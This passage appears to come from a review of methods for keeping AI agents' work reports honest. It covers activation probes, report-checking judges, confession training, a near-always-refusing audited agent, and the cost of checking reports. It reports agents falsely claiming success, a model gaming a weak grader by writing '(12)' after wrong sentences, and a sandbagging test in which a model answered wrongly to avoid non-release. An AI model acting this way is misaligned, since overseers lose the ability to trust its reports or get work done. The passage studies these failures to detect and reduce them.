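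Goal-Autopilot came close to refusing every job, which would have guaranteed no false successes. Across all the tasks, 93% of its stops happened because the audit rejected the plan before the agent had done anything. On a set of smaller tasks, it finished 27% of jobs correctly and falsely claimed success in 1.7% of runs, compared with 3.3% for StateFlow, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that required checks make an agent's claims more reliable while still letting it finish hard jobs.

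Deng argues that when nobody is watching, an agent should stop and admit it hasn't finished rather than give a confident wrong answer, since someone can then take over the job or try again. This is often true, but a principal who receives 745 unfinished jobs still has to get them done. The method also restricts only the claim that the job is done, so an agent can still leave a problem out of its summary if no check covers it.

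### Warning signs inside the model

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may show that a false report is likely before the agent writes it. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to look for such signs in the activations. The training and test data came from 3,210 runs by three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some runs used Guo and colleagues' tasks with missing files and broken tools, and others used similar tasks in which everything worked. People marked the reports that claimed a success the run didn't support.

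The probe estimates the probability that a report is false by combining activations from the agent's first step, the two or three most recent steps and the current one. Given one false and one faithful report, it rated the false one as riskier 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The language-model judges used for comparison, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, reached at most 84%, even when given the record of the work. A stronger judge might narrow the gap. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from detecting broken tools, because in the data every run with working tools had a faithful report.

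When the estimate goes above 50%, MCAIR interrupts the agent to check whether the evidence supports its progress, whether any tool failed, and whether it needs to disclose a substitute source. MCAIR repeats the check before the agent delivers its report. The table gives the share of false reports.

| Model | What the instructions stressed | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Not giving up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
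| Gemma3-12B | Nothing in particular | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Reporting failures honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not giving up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing in particular | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reporting failures honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |

Rates fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points. Asking for honesty without MCAIR also helped, and more than halved Qwen3-8B's rate. Xu and colleagues excluded incomplete outputs from these rates, so a correction would also lower an agent's rate if it made the agent leave a report unfinished instead of writing a false one.

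MCAIR makes reports match the record more closely, but the agent still writes the corrected version. MCAIR also requires access to the model's activations, which a developer has but most customers don't.

A principal without that access can have another model compare the report with the agent's log. Yang and colleagues built such a tool, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It looks for the kinds of error they found in real reports, such as claims of success that go beyond what the tests showed. On 419 real reports it scored 93% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying faithful and unfaithful reports. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

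### A second report scored only for honesty

Training can also reduce an agent's reason to hide bad news. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second report, called a confession, that a model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions and policies the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and admissions in the confession can't lower the main answer's score.

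An example shows why the task and the report have to be scored separately. Suppose an agent cheats on a task and gets 1 point because the first grader doesn't notice. It then writes a report for a second grader, who gives it 1 point if he accepts the report. He always accepts an honest admission and accepts a false denial 60% of the time.

| If the second grader learns of the cheat | Average score for admitting it | Average score for denying it |
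|---|---|---|
| The agent loses its first point | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The agent keeps its first point | 2.0 | 1.6 |

When the answer and the confession are scored separately, the agent does better to confess, even though the grader scoring the confession is easy to fool. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be the easier way to get a good confession score. A model that has cheated can point to what it did, and a grader can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for hidden ones.

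OpenAI tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader missed more and more of its errors. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

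Across several tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it didn't confess would be higher. If it had broken its instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion.

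In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made the model more likely to name the instruction it had broken, where before it had often only expressed doubt. This may reflect more thorough confessions as well as more honest ones. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which the model was told that developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay within that limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but a principal worried about steering most needs to know why the model gave wrong answers.

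A confession that reports no problems is also hard to check, because the grader has to examine the whole answer to confirm it. And a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about while leaving out something they didn't think to ask about.

In a reporting loop, the principal may act on a confession. If the agent admits that a build is faulty, she will order a repair, and the agent may find that job harder. Scoring the confession separately from the previous answer doesn't prevent this. If the confession's score in training also depended on success at the next job, the agent would again have a reason to hide the fault, so developers would have to keep later results out of that score too.

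Other methods also train models to report honestly. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) found that models trained to admit factual mistakes also revealed hidden objectives when questioned. Detection scored 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model, which lied. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't make the main model worse at its job, and developers can make the reporter as cautious as they like.

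### What checking costs

People delegate work to save time, and checking the agent's reports uses up some of that time. A principal can save effort by mainly checking claims of success, since all the false reports in *AgentSWE* were claims of success. But if she never checks reports of failure, an agent that finds repairs easier than other work can report working builds as broken without being caught.

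A user can compare the time lost to false reports with the time spent checking them. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time. They separately found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports. If every report with such a claim led to the same follow-up, the agent would lose an average of about 4.7 minutes per report across all reports. A ten-minute check of every report would then take more time than it saved. This calculation leaves out the user's time and any damage from errors that nobody noticed, either of which could reverse the result.

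In the build example, the independent check stops the naive principal from continuing with 35 faulty builds in a hundred. If each mistake wastes two hours, the check is worth up to 42 minutes per build. Suppose she has a much better agent, and only 4% of its "sound" reports are false. The same check would catch half of those, so it would be worth only 2.4 minutes per report. She would reasonably check less often, and a rare false report would then be more likely to determine her next instruction.
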